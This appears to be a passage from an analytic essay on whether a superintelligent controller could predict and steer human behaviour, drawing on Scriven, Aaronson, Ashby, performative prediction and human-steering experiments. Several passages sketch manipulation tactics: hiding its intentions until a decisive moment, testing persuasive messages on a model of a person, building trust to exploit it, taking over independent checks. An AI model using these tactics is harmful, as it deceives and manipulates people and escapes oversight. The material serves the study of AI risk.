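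A controller may also need only a partial forecast. Almost anyone can predict that next January in London will be colder than July, even though nobody can predict whether it will rain on a given day. Similarly, the baker doesn't need to know exactly what his customer is thinking if he knows that she buys a bun more often when she isn't in a hurry. Each new observation also replaces an error that has been growing with a small one. The horizon is therefore a serious obstacle to a plan that depends on what one person will do in three years, but a much smaller one to a system that watches the person every day.

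### The person who wants to be unpredictable

Unlike a storm, a person can learn of a forecast and act on it. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, the philosopher Michael Scriven (1965) gives the example of an insurance agent who refuses to cover a motorist because of his record. The motorist realises that the agent expects another accident, drives more carefully and proves the agent wrong. Scriven asks what would happen if a person set out to prove a prediction about them wrong.

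He called such a person "contrapredictive", meaning that they value defying a prediction more than anything they lose by it. Suppose the bakery customer values coffee at 3 and tea at 1, and gets an extra *u* from surprising the baker. If *u* is greater than 2, the difference between her best and worst options, she will always choose the drink she thinks he has not predicted.

Scriven then assumed that she knows all the information the baker uses, including his methods, and can work out what it implies before she has to choose. Suppose it implies that she will order coffee. She works this out and orders tea, so the prediction is false. If it implies tea, she orders coffee. So the information either contains a mistake or implies no prediction. This goes further than the familiar point that announcing a prediction can spoil it, since the baker has announced nothing. Scriven concluded that the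 baker cannot make the prediction even in secret.

Scriven used an experiment to argue that she could defy the baker's prediction even if he knew everything about her. A predictor guesses aloud whether Scriven will turn his head left or right, and Scriven turns it the other way. Each guess has a one in two chance of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have said. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is 1 in 1,024, so Scriven has almost certainly defied at least one prediction that an all-knowing predictor would have made.

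In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson found that the argument tacitly assumes both the baker and the customer have enough time and computing power to finish their calculations. The customer needs enough to reproduce the baker's calculation, or she can't defy his prediction. The baker needs enough to finish his own, or his failure only shows that he was a poor predictor. But each calculation depends on the other. In the simplest case, the baker has to work through her whole calculation and then a little more, so his amount of calculation *P* must be greater than hers, *A*. She has to work through his calculation and then react to it, so *A* must also be greater than *P*, which is impossible.

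The assumption is easy to miss because two similar statements are true. For any customer there could be a baker with enough computing power to predict her, and for any baker there could be a customer with enough to avoid his prediction. It does not follow that the same baker and customer could each have enough to succeed against the other. Lewis and Richardson also considered a customer who can put off her choice for as long as her calculation takes. She would be unpredictable, but a baker with the same freedom would keep calculating too, and neither would ever finish. They saw no reason to think that endless calculation is possible, even in principle.

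Their reply seems right, and it reduces Scriven's proof to a contest of computing power, much like Hibbard's game of zeros and ones. That puts people at a disadvantage, because premise 2 concerns a predictor that is smarter than they are. The predictor may need only a small lead. Aaronson notes that a program that takes about *n*^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that takes *n*² steps, where *n* is the size of the input. He adds that the predictor can prove its success without spoiling the prediction by sealing it in an envelope for the person to open afterwards.

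Scriven's argument still has some practical value because acting on a forecast can reveal it. When the baker starts making coffee as the customer crosses the road, he reveals his prediction, and she needs no computing power to ask for tea instead. Scriven advised anyone with secret information about an opponent to save it for a very large gain, because using it gives the secret away. A controller that followed this advice would seem harmless until the decision most important to its goals. A person is also protected only if they suspect a forecast and care enough to defy it, and few people care that much about their choice of drink.

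### Forecasts that come true after publication

A controller sometimes has to announce its forecast, or wants to. People's reactions to the announcement don't always make the forecast wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and a paper by Herbert Simon on elections both showed this in 1954.

Suppose a candidate would get 54% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some voters like to back a winner, so each point above 50 in a published forecast *F* brings her another half a point. Her share is then *V* = 54 + 0.5(*F* − 50). If a pollster publishes 54, she will get 56, and if the pollster publishes 56, she will get 57. But a forecast of 58 will be right, because 54 + 0.5 × 8 = 58.

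A forecast that makes itself true in this way is called a fixed point. One must exist whenever the vote changes smoothly with the forecast. If the forecast is 0, the vote can't be lower than the forecast, and if the forecast is 100, the vote can't be higher. Somewhere in between, the two must be equal. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this reasoning to many quantities at once. (Votes come in whole numbers, so in a small electorate even the best forecast might be slightly off.)

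The reasoning fails if the vote jumps, and Scriven pointed out that it may well jump at 50%, where the forecast changes from one winner to the other. Suppose the candidate gets 53% after any forecast of 50% or below, but only 47% after any higher forecast, because some of her supporters desert her when a forecast shows her winning. Then no published forecast can be right, and the pollster can't even name the winner correctly. Scriven also noted that Simon's pollster has to know how people would have voted without a forecast and how forecasts change their votes, and that the voters must not know these things. A single rich voter who paid for the same research could make the forecast wrong. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a similar problem in a model of a whole economy, where a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it rests on a very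 narrow class of data.

Reactions to forecasts sometimes make accurate public prediction impossible, but they can also help a controller. If depositors believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, and if they believe it is safe, it survives. Either forecast can come true, so a forecaster whom everyone trusts can steer the depositors by choosing which one to publish.

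### Uncertainty without probabilities

A controller that can't predict exactly what someone will do may still be able to calculate the odds. Aaronson's main question is whether physics could make even that impossible. He distinguishes ordinary randomness from "Knightian" uncertainty, economists' term for uncertainty that people have no agreed way to express as probabilities. Physicists can't predict when a radioactive atom will decay, but they can calculate the odds precisely. Nobody has a comparable way to calculate the odds that humans will make contact with extraterrestrials in the next 500 years.

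Human choices would need a source for this stronger kind of uncertainty, and Aaronson suggests the exact quantum state of the early universe. The no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics rules out copying an arbitrary unknown quantum state, and measuring such a state reveals only a little about it and destroys the rest. He calls a quantum bit a "freebit" if even the most complete physical description of it leaves Knightian uncertainty. Suppose a photon carrying a freebit reaches someone's brain and slightly disturbs the molecules near a channel in a neuron. The channel opens, the neuron fires, and chaos amplifies the difference until it changes a decision whose odds no scanner could have provided in advance.

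The proposal has demanding conditions. The amplification must happen quickly enough to matter, so ten seconds would presumably be fine and a year would not. The photon must not leave other traces that a predictor could measure instead. Its state must also not depend on any ordinary object along the way, such as a laser in the next room, because a predictor could examine that object. Radiation left over from the early universe is a possible carrier, but Aaronson admits that this raises the awkward question of whether people lose their freedom when they go down a deep mine. He says he is sceptical of the picture himself, and claims only that it is coherent and that evidence could refute it.

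Aaronson also reports an objection from some Bayesians, who deny that Knightian uncertainty exists because anyone's probabilities can be inferred from the bets they would accept. He replies that a rational person may decline both sides of a bet, and that two rational people may start from different assumptions with nothing to settle who is right. The physicist Victor Stenger argued that the universe began too hot for its initial state to contain any interesting information. Aaronson answers that this ignores the role of gravity, which physicists do not yet understand well enough. Another critic thought that brains would stay unpredictable for more ordinary reasons, and compared using the no-cloning theorem to hiring the world's most powerful lawyer to fight a parking ticket. That comparison would be fair if the predictor were an ordinary person. But if we imagine a machine with unlimited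 technology, we can assume that it overcomes any practical obstacle, and only the laws of physics are sure to limit it.

In the objection Aaronson takes most seriously, a computer runs an intelligent program and breaks ties between equally good options by using the movements of a gerbil in a box. If the gerbil's movements are uncertain in the Knightian sense, so are the program's choices, but it seems absurd that a gerbil could give the program freedom. Aaronson replies that the gerbil can be disconnected, whereas the noise in a brain may be inseparable from its thinking. Whether the unpredictability counts as freedom makes no difference to the question of control, because a gerbil would frustrate a controller as well as noise in a brain would.

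Even if Aaronson is right, a controller could often work with ranges. Suppose the baker knows only that the chance of selling a bun is between 0.1 and 0.3 on an ordinary morning, and between 0.4 and 0.6 when the customer can smell fresh baking. Baking improves his chances wherever in those ranges the true figures lie, so he should bake. Knightian uncertainty would stop him only if the ranges overlapped so much that he couldn't tell which option was better.

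### Where the limits protect people

These limits don't refute premise 2 as stated, because they apply where there is no regularity to learn, or none that lasts long enough to use. But they do refute the stronger claim that enough intelligence can foresee anything a person will do. Closely balanced decisions far in the future are probably impossible to predict, and so are ideas nobody has had yet, if Karl Popper was right that no one can predict the growth of knowledge.

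How much these limits on prediction help people depends on what the controller wants. Suppose it needs any one of 20 officials to sign a document, and each will agree with a probability of 0.2. If the officials decide independently, the chance that at least one signs is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or nearly 99%. The controller doesn't have to know which one will sign, and it can keep its estimates secret so that the officials can't deliberately act against them. If only one particular official can sign, the controller has a 20% chance of success, and an official who refuses may report the attempt.

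## What control needs beyond prediction

A good model of a person is not enough to control them, and sometimes it isn't necessary. Astronomers can predict a solar eclipse to the minute decades in advance, but they can't postpone it. Premise 3, that whoever has learned people's regularities can control them, has the same problem when a controller has no means of acting on what it knows. Control also requires inputs that the controller can set, knowledge of what those inputs cause, and enough different actions to cope with everything else that affects the person. In other ways, control requires less than prediction does. A thermostat keeps a room warm without a weather forecast, and a locked door stops people whose plans nobody has guessed.

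### Messages and moods

In a LessWrong post, Habryka (2025), in *Diagonalization*, sketched how prediction could turn into control. He imagines an agent that can cheaply predict everything a smaller agent will do, including how it will react to the larger agent's attempts to predict it. The larger agent can then treat the smaller one like any other part of the environment. To get anywhere near this position, it has to collect information about the smaller agent and build a model, run the model to get predictions, and search for inputs that reliably produce the action it wants. (Habryka also derives defences from these steps, by asking what would make each one harder.)

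On a strict reading of "reliably", an input gives control only if it produces the wanted action for every value of the inputs that the controller can't set. Suppose the baker wants his customer to buy a bun and can put one of three signs on the counter. Whether she buys one depends only on the sign and her mood, which he can't set.

| Sign | In a hurry | Not in a hurry |
|---|---|---|
| "Fresh from the oven" | No bun | Bun |
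| "Only one left" | Bun | No bun |
| "Free with coffee" | Bun | Bun |

The third sign works in both moods, so the baker can put it up without knowing the customer's mood. In symbols, there is an *x* such that *f*(*x*, *d*) = *y* for every *d*, where *x* is the sign, *d* the mood, *y* the purchase of a bun, and *f* the function that the table describes.

If we change one cell so that she refuses the free bun when she is in a hurry, because her hands are full, no sign works in both moods. Suppose she is in a hurry on six mornings out of ten and the baker can't tell which. His best choice is then "Only one left", and she buys a bun 60% of the time. He doesn't control her, but he has a lot of influence, since she would otherwise buy a bun one morning in ten.

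The baker can regain control by checking her mood before he chooses the sign, because each mood still has a sign that works. But if "Only one left" also stops working when she is in a hurry, every entry in that column becomes "No bun". On those mornings he can still predict her perfectly, but no sign will get her to buy a bun.

Each cell is a causal claim, so past records may mislead the baker, as they did with the umbrella. He has to experiment on her or have a model good enough to replace the experiments.

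A controller that writes text has far more than three messages to choose from, and people have more than two moods. Suppose there are 20 moods, and each message has an even chance of working in each mood, independently of the other moods. About one message in a million (1 in 2²⁰) will work in all 20. Nobody could try a million messages on one person, but a controller with a good model of that person could try them on the model, and the person would never see the failures. This is probably the best argument for premise 3.

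However, the search needs a very accurate model to achieve control. If the model is right about 90% of the cells and its errors are independent, a message it predicts will work in all 20 moods will do so only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). At 99% accuracy, the figure rises to 82%. The 90% model falls well short of control, but it can still allow a great deal of influence, because the chosen message would work in 18 of the 20 moods on average.

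Habryka admits that his model is messy when applied to real life. It leaves out third parties, such as an auditor or a friend, and ignores what an agent gives up by acting. He also says that predicting everything about another agent as often as one likes runs into the limits of computability. One commenter objected that there is probably no useful way to rank agents by whether one contains another, because a Python program can print a Java program that prints the original Python program, and neither is bigger. Habryka answered that he had not meant to rank all agents and found the picture useful for the extreme case.

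The inputs that a controller can set may also change. In *Paranoia*, an earlier post, Habryka describes a buyer who wants an independent inspection of a used car, until the salesman mentions that he runs an inspection business too. The buyer was relying on the inspector being outside the salesman's control. A controller that can take over such checks has more options and fewer outside inputs to worry about.

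### Enough different moves

When the baker had to match his sign to the customer's mood, he needed two signs for two moods. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), turned this into a general law. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives it as

*V*(*E*) ≥ *V*(*D*) − *V*(*R*) − *K*

where *V* stands for variety, which one can measure as the logarithm of the number of possibilities. *D* is the set of disturbances, *R* the set of moves the regulator can make, and *E* the set of outcomes that still occur. *K* is the variety that disappears without any action by the regulator, which engineers call buffering.

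Suppose there are eight kinds of morning and the baker has two moves. Suppose also that there is no buffering, so the same move always gives different outcomes on different kinds of morning. He must use one of the moves on at least four kinds of morning, so there are at least four different outcomes. In bits, the variety of the mornings (3) minus the variety of his moves (1) leaves at least 2 bits of variety in the outcomes. He needs eight moves to get the same outcome every time.

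Principia Cybernetica Web points out that a controller does not always need at least as much variety as whatever it controls, although people often quote the law that way, without *K*. A bacterium looking for food has only two actions, increasing or reducing its random movement, but it copes with a complicated environment because that movement usually takes it somewhere better. The sign that worked in both moods is another exception, since the customer's own reactions removed the difference between the moods.

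Under the law, moves count as different only if their effects differ, so even a machine that can write any sentence may have too few. A thousand differently worded appeals are no better than one if they all fail when the person is in the same mood. People's steadiness can help or hinder the controller, depending on what it wants. The customer's coffee habit survives rain, late trains and bad news, so a controller that wants her to drink coffee needs hardly any moves, but most efforts to make her give it up will fail.

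### The good regulator theorem

A well-known theorem seems to connect models with control much more closely. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator that responds to the state *S* of a system with an action *R*. The state and the action together determine an outcome, *Z* = ψ(*R*, *S*). They counted regulation as successful if the entropy of *Z* is as low as the available actions allow, meaning the outcome varies as little as possible.

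Suppose that in one state the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome *z*₁ and sometimes one that leads to *z*₂. If it always chose whichever outcome is more common overall, the outcome probabilities would become more uneven and the entropy would fall. A regulator that has minimised the entropy must therefore produce only one outcome in each state. It might still choose at random between actions that lead to that outcome, but this is needless complexity, because it could always take the same one without raising the entropy. The simplest optimal regulator therefore always takes the same action in the same state, so *R* = *h*(*S*) for some function *h*.

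*A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, a LessWrong post, works through an example with three equally likely states. The regulator gets outcome *z*₁ in two of them. In the third, it picks at random, with equal probability, between an action that gives *z*₁ and one that gives *z*₃. Overall, *z*₁ has probability 5/6 and *z*₃ has probability 1/6, so the entropy is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always picks the action that gives *z*₁, the outcome never varies and the entropy is zero.

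In the good regulator theorem, "model" means only that the regulator's action depends on the system's state in a fixed way. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that Conant and Ashby's paper may have the "most misleading title and summary" he had seen in mathematics, because people normally take making a model to mean reconstructing how a system works. The proof also doesn't cover every good regulator, since Conant and Ashby acknowledged that needlessly complex ones can do equally well.

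The theorem would not support premise 3 even with the usual meaning of "model". Even if every good regulator is a model, a good model need not be a good regulator. The theorem also takes the regulator's actions and their effects as given. If an astronomer waves at the sun during an eclipse, her actions have no effect on the outcome, so ψ ignores *R*. All her actions are then equally good, and an astronomer who always waves with the same hand meets the definition of the simplest optimal regulator. The theorem also counts a regulator as good if it keeps entropy low, whether or not anyone wants the result. The LessWrong post mentions a thermostat that holds a room at 350°F, which counts as good because the temperature hardly ever varies.

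Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, proved a version that covers many more cases. They call an agent a good regulator if there is some set of starting states from which the agent and its environment stay for ever within acceptable limits, such as a room temperature of 19 to 25°C. An observer can then always interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them with new information. But the observer supplies the interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues use this to explain how many simple artificial creatures can do their tasks with no apparent model. Their definition is weaker than control as defined here, because it doesn't require the agent to succeed from every starting state.

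### Control with a poor forecast

A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is too cold and off when it is too warm. Richard Kennaway, commenting on the LessWrong explanation, argued that the theorem doesn't cover thermostats because they measure the outcome (the room's temperature) and not the disturbance (the weather). Conant and Ashby had claimed that the theorem covers regulators that respond only to errors, and other commenters tried to fit the thermostat in by splitting time into steps. Either way, the thermostat works without data on the weather, the walls or the number of people in the room.

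Feedback of this kind can also keep a chaotic system under control beyond its prediction horizon. In the pinball example, the error in the ball's position grows fivefold with every collision. Suppose a magnet under the table can nudge the ball after each collision, and someone measures the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre each time and corrects any error they see. The remaining error grows to at most half a millimetre by the next collision, and they correct it again. The ball can stay within half a millimetre of its intended path for as long as the corrections continue, though nobody could have forecast its position ten collisions ahead.

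A controller might be able to steer a person whose decisions it can't predict a year in advance if it talks to them every day. It has to keep observing them, and its inputs must be strong enough to correct each deviation before the next one grows. If it loses contact, the deviations start growing again.

Another weakness of feedback is that it corrects an error only after the error has occurred. Conant and Ashby used the example of a cow, whose brain triggers more heat production once its blood has cooled. The cow's skin also senses cold air directly, so its body can start to warm up before the blood cools. Conant and Ashby considered the first method inferior because it can never remove all the variation in temperature. A few mornings without a sale do the baker little harm, but a controller that wants an official to break the law may get only one attempt, because the official might report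 the first clumsy offer. Feedback is least useful for single, rare decisions, which are also the hardest to forecast.

An observer can also be confident about how a process will end without knowing the steps. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website of a book about AI risk, gives the example of the chess engine Stockfish 17. A weaker player can't predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win. The engine doesn't have to guess its opponent's moves either, because it looks for moves that work against any reply. According to the same page, as AI systems that steer events in the real world got smarter, their steps would become harder to predict and their success easier to predict. That seems right for a contest with fixed rules that nobody can leave, but people dealing with a controller can sometimes bring in new resources, ask a friend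 for help or change the rules when they start to lose, which chess players can't do.

Force and money can replace a detailed model. If the baker locks the door, his customer stays inside whether she is angry, bored or late for work. In the table, a locked door gives the same result in every column. In Ashby's formula, it adds to *K*, so the baker doesn't need a separate response to each reason for leaving. Nearly everyone would also eat a bun for £1,000, and the baker would need to know only that people like money. Removing the alternatives, for example by selling only buns, can be cheaper.

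This weakens both premise 3 and the reply to the argument. Novel behaviour interferes with a model, but a locked door still stops someone who has thought of a new reason to leave. However, a machine that starts without control of doors, money or authority would have to get it from people. Premise 3 may therefore matter most at the beginning, when the machine's only power is its influence over people.

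### When using a model changes people

A regularity in people's behaviour may disappear when a controller tries to use it, even if the controller has a good model and suitable inputs. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas made this criticism of the models that governments used to choose their policies. Suppose that, in the past, unemployment was lower in years of high inflation because firms that saw unexpectedly high prices took on more workers. If a government then raises inflation every year to create jobs, firms and workers will come to expect it and allow for it when they agree wages. Prices will rise without the extra jobs, because the relation in the old data, though real, depended on the inflation being unexpected.

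Lucas's point is a strong objection to a controller that learns only surface patterns. It is weaker against one that models how people form their expectations, because the way they form them may stay the same when the policy changes. The baker's customer might get used to the smell of buns at five to eight and stop noticing it, or she might start skipping breakfast at home because she expects a bun. If the baker knows what she expects and wants, he has some chance of predicting which will happen.

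Machine learning researchers have given the problem a precise form. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. Their example is a bank that judges a borrower likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write 𝒟(θ) for the distribution of data that results when someone uses a model with parameters θ. The expected error of the model is then

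PR(θ) = E<sub>*Z*∼𝒟(θ)</sub> ℓ(*Z*; θ)

where ℓ is the error on a single case *Z*. The parameters appear twice, so there are two ways to reduce the error. The model can fit people's present behaviour better, or it can move people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, call the first learning and the second steering.

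One of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a biased coin, shows the difference well if the coin becomes a customer. Suppose coffee lovers order coffee 70% of the time. The baker launches an app that shows each of them a forecast, and every point by which the forecast exceeds 50 adds a quarter of a point to their chance of ordering coffee. If the baker keeps updating the forecast to match what they order, it climbs from 70% to about 76.7%, a fixed point like the pollster's. At this point, the model is "performatively stable", because the new data give the baker no reason to change it. (Tea lovers are the mirror image.)

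An exaggerated forecast can have a smaller error than the stable one, though. If the app shows 90%, coffee lovers order coffee 80% of the time. The forecast is ten points too high, but the average squared error falls from 0.179 to 0.170, because people who order coffee 80% of the time are easier to predict. The baker would never reach this forecast by updating on new data alone, because he would have to know how people respond to forecasts he hasn't yet shown them. A controller rewarded only for accurate predictions could therefore have a reason to make people more predictable by exaggerating its forecasts.

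Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles down if people don't react too strongly to changes in the model and the error function is well behaved. Otherwise, it can fail to settle. Suppose the coffee lovers dislike the app, and each extra point in the forecast lowers their chance of ordering coffee by 1.2 points. Successive forecasts are then 70%, 46%, 75% and 40%, and the swings keep growing. These swings make the customers harder to predict, but the baker can stop them by moving only halfway to each new figure. The forecasts then go from 70% to 58% and settle at about 59%. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, describes a more general method that slows down retraining to prevent large jumps.

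These results assume that the same model always produces the same behaviour, however often people have seen it. The assumption fails when people gradually work out what the app is doing or talk to each other about it. Researchers have extended the theory in several directions, but the basic guarantee covers only a population that reacts to the model without ever learning about it.

### How far a platform can move people

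The ability to steer depends on more than the model. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how far a firm can change its users' behaviour:

*P* = sup<sub>*f*</sub> (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*u*</sub> E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*<sub>*f*</sub>(*u*))]

Here *n* is the number of users, *z*(*u*) is what user *u* does now, and *z*<sub>*f*</sub>(*u*) is what the same user would do if the firm took action *f*. The firm's power is the largest average distance it could move users with any one of its available actions. Measuring this does not require knowing the firm's aims or how good its predictions are.

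Hardt and colleagues showed that a firm with little performative power can gain very little by steering people rather than fitting a model to the behaviour it already sees. In their theoretical market, a monopoly that can treat each user differently has the most power, because users will put up with changes that cost them up to the value of the service. If the bakery is worth £2 a day more to the customer than her next best option, the baker can make her adapt in ways that cost her up to £2 a day. If an identical bakery opens next door, his power can fall to zero, even though he knows as much about her as before.

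In this theory, people in the market understand what they would lose from a change and respond rationally. Deception works on people who don't understand their loss, so competition may protect them less than the theory implies. The second bakery also wouldn't help if the same controller ran both.

The measure counts movement in any direction, so even a high value would not show that a firm can get people to do what it wants. One of the real effects that Hardt and colleagues use as a lower bound is also small. Moving an advertisement from the second position on a page to the first adds 0.0048 clicks per view, an increase of 21%, or about one extra click for every 208 views. That is worth a lot to an advertiser with millions of views, but it is almost useless to a controller that needs one particular person to click.

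## Experiments that steer choices with a learned model

Premise 3 is about a controller using what it has learned about people to move them towards a chosen action. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) tested this about as directly as anyone has. Two of them had already helped show that recurrent networks are good at predicting which of two buttons people will choose. All three now used such networks to work out which inputs would steer people.

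### Practising on a model before meeting people

The researchers first trained a recurrent network on records of people doing a task under ordinary conditions. After each round, the network takes in what the person did, what reward they got and what is now on the screen. It updates a short list of numbers that summarises the person's history, then uses that list to calculate a probability for each possible next action. The networks were tiny by current standards, with ten units in the one for the main task.

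The researchers then froze this network and trained a second system, the controller, on it. The controller sets the rewards or the pictures, the frozen network responds roughly as a person would, and the controller earns points when the response serves its goal. Over hundreds of thousands of training steps, it learns by trial and error which inputs raise its score, both immediately and later. As in the example of the 20 moods, the controller practises on a model because nobody could run that many rounds on volunteers.

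Finally, the researchers ran the controller on new people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The frozen network now tracked each person's real choices instead of making its own, and it updated the summary of their history that the controller used to choose its next move.

The training records came from experiments in which the experimenters set the rewards, pictures or repayments independently of what the participants wanted. The records therefore show what those inputs cause, and the umbrella problem hardly arises. A controller with only records of people's ordinary lives would start at a disadvantage.

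### Equal rewards, unequal choices

In the main task, participants chose 100 times between a square on the left of the screen and one on the right. A smiley face meant they had won a cent, and a sad face meant they had won nothing. The controller's goal was to make them choose one square, the target, as often as possible. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't just reward every choice of the target. But participants saw only the result for the square they chose, so they never learned about a reward on the other one.

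Suppose someone chooses the target with probability 0.9 in half of 100 rounds and 0.5 in the other half, which gives 70 target choices on average. The controller puts all 50 rewards, 25 on each square, in the rounds where the probability is 0.9. On average, the person finds 22.5 of the target's rewards and 2.5 of the other square's. The person therefore finds a reward on about 32% of target choices (22.5 out of 70) and 8% of choices of the other square (2.5 out of 30), even though each square has a reward in a quarter of the rounds.

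The controller learned tactics of this kind without instructions. In simulations, it began with a run of rewards on the target. Once the simulated person had settled there, it used up the other square's rewards when the person would not see them. It also began to reward the target only occasionally, which saved rewards for later and barely reduced the person's preference. If the person strayed, it briefly gave more rewards on the target. One simulated person tended to return to the target immediately after trying the other square and getting no reward, so the controller put a reward on the other square in the round when the person was likely to return to the target.

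Dezfouli and colleagues trained the network on 484 people and tested the controller on 157 others, who chose the target 70% of the time, compared with about 50% expected without steering. That is a large influence, given that the system could not change how many rewards each option carried, but it is still far from control. If each choice is independent, someone who picks the target 70% of the time has less than a 3% chance of picking it ten times in a row.

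The controller reached 76.4% against the frozen network. The researchers suggest that the 157 people may have differed from those who supplied the training data. They also warn that a controller can create reward sequences that are rare in ordinary sessions, and that the network may predict poorly on them.

The 76.4% result also shows a limit of modelling. The controller was tested on the same system it had practised on, so its model had no error, yet almost a quarter of the choices were still not the target choice. A better-trained controller might have found a better strategy. But much of the shortfall probably came from the rule about rewards and the randomness in the simulated choices, and a more accurate model of people would not remove either.

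### Mistakes and misplaced trust

The go/no-go task tests whether people can hold back a habitual response. In each of 350 rounds, participants had to press the space bar if they saw a common picture, such as an orange circle, and do nothing if they saw a rare one, such as a blue triangle. The controller's task was to cause mistakes. It could only choose when the rare pictures appeared, and these had to make up exactly 10% of the total. It worked in an open loop, meaning it received no information about how each participant was responding.

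The 139 people who faced the controller made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 among the 770 people who saw the pictures in random order. The controller moved the rare pictures towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes, but spread them out enough to keep people from becoming alert. The 23% increase amounts to about two extra mistakes in 350 rounds. Dezfouli and colleagues consider any significant change an achievement in such a simple task, which seems fair because the controller could only change when the pictures appeared. They left out anyone with 32 or more errors, so the experiment provides little evidence about the least careful participants.

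The trust game comes closest to ordinary life. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units, worth a cent each, and can send any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the investor sends, and the trustee can return any part of the total. Participants played the investor and the controller played the trustee. In earlier data from 232 people whose trustee repaid at random, investors generally sent more after a generous repayment. A trustee trying to maximise its own earnings therefore has to return some money to build trust, but no more than it can win back.

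One controller, trained to earn as much as possible, played against 209 people. It repaid generously at the start, then cut its repayments sharply, and returned nothing in the last round. When an investor sent very little early on, it sometimes returned as much as 75%. For example, an investor who sends 4 units, which become 12, gets 9 back. That leaves them with 25 units instead of 20, so they have a good reason to send more next time. The controller earned significantly more than the random trustee.

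Confidence tricksters have used this tactic for centuries, but the machine found it without being told, by practising on a network with only three units. The researchers also trained a controller to make both players' earnings as equal as possible. Playing against 155 people, this controller narrowed the gap in earnings, again by repaying generously early on to encourage larger investments.

### A strategy for the wrong learner

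The most informative test for premise 3 involved no people. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that many researchers use as a model of how people learn from rewards. It keeps an estimate *Q* of each option's value and updates it after every outcome:

*Q* ← *Q* + α(*r* − *Q*)

Here *r* is 1 for a reward and 0 for none, and α sets the speed of learning. If α is 0.2 and an option's estimate is 0.5, a reward raises it to 0.6 and the lack of one lowers it to 0.4. The algorithm then chooses the option with the higher estimate more often.

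Dezfouli and colleagues trained another controller on data from 1,000 simulated Q-learners. It gave the target a few rewards in the first half and the other square none, which was enough to keep the learner at the target 70 to 80% of the time. Only towards the end did it use up the other square's rewards. The researchers then swapped the two controllers' opponents:

| Controller trained to steer | Target choices by the model of Q-learners | Target choices by the model of people |
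|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | 73.8% | 58.1% |
| People | 55.2% | 76.4% |

Relative to the 50% expected by chance, the first controller lost about two-thirds of its effect when it faced the wrong type of learner, and the second lost about four-fifths. The strategies did not transfer well between Q-learners and people, even though both return to options that have rewarded them and a casual observer might struggle to tell their choices apart.

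Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, had found the same pattern in simulations of the two-square task. The best fixed reward schedule they could calculate from the correct model got a Q-learner to choose the target 64% of the time. A schedule calculated from CATIE, a different model of human choice, got only 53%. The simplest plan they tried, which put all the target's rewards at the beginning and all the other option's at the end, did slightly better than the CATIE schedule, at 55%. Letting the controller respond to each choice raised the figure to 70% with the correct model but didn't help with the wrong one, which got 52%.

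This supports a weaker version of statement (a), that a model gives no means of steering behaviour outside it. The mismatched strategies kept a little influence, presumably because the learners have something in common. None of these learners was trying to escape the model, so the experiments did not test deliberate novelty.

### A competition between models and intuition

Dan and Loewenstein ran their simulations for their announcement of the Choice Engineering Competition, which tested whether quantitative models steer people better than psychological rules of thumb do. They call the first approach "choice engineering" and the second "choice architecture". Entrants allocated 25 rewards to each of two options over 100 rounds, as in the two-square task. One track was for fixed schedules, of which there are about 6 × 10⁴⁶, and the other was for programs that could respond to each choice. The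 organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people from Mechanical Turk and assigned more participants to the entries that were doing best.

Two *Nature Communications* papers about the results seem to contradict each other. In *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) concluded that choice engineering was the most successful method. Technion UK (2025) reported this as showing that mathematical models can influence people more effectively than psychological intuition. But in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) reported that an algorithm based on intuition had beaten every other entry in either track.

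Their algorithm, RaCaS, is short for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick". *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of its designers, traces the idea to informal tests in which colleagues clicked through hundreds of rounds and kept saying they had worked out the logic. So the designers decided to give people a pattern to work out. At first, every second click on the target wins a reward. The gap then grows in stages until only every fifth click wins, and shrinks again towards the end. Trying the other option breaks the pattern, which resumes only once the person has committed to the target again. RaCaS places the other option's rewards in rounds where someone committed to the target will miss them, and saves any left over for the final rounds.

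The organisers tested two versions of RaCaS on 262 people in total. People chose the target 70.4% of the time with one version and 69.2% with the other. The combined rate was 69.8%, about five percentage points higher than with the best fixed schedule.

The papers are compatible if the organisers' conclusion applies to fixed schedules, the subject of their earlier 2023 preprint. The winning fixed schedule reportedly came from CATIE. If so, the model that was worst at steering simulated Q-learners was the best at steering real people, which is further evidence that people are not Q-learners. The winner only narrowly beat intuition, though. According to *Behind RaCaS*, its designers also entered a fixed schedule built from rules of thumb, such as the idea that people rarely switch straight after a reward. It scored about 64%, which was not significantly different from the winner's score.

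The competition suggests that a good model helps a controller that must decide everything in advance, and that watching the person adds several more points. It doesn't show that models beat intuition in general, or the reverse. RaCaS also used a model in the broad sense of this debate, because its designers expected people to stay with a pattern and leave when it broke, though they never wrote this regularity as an equation.

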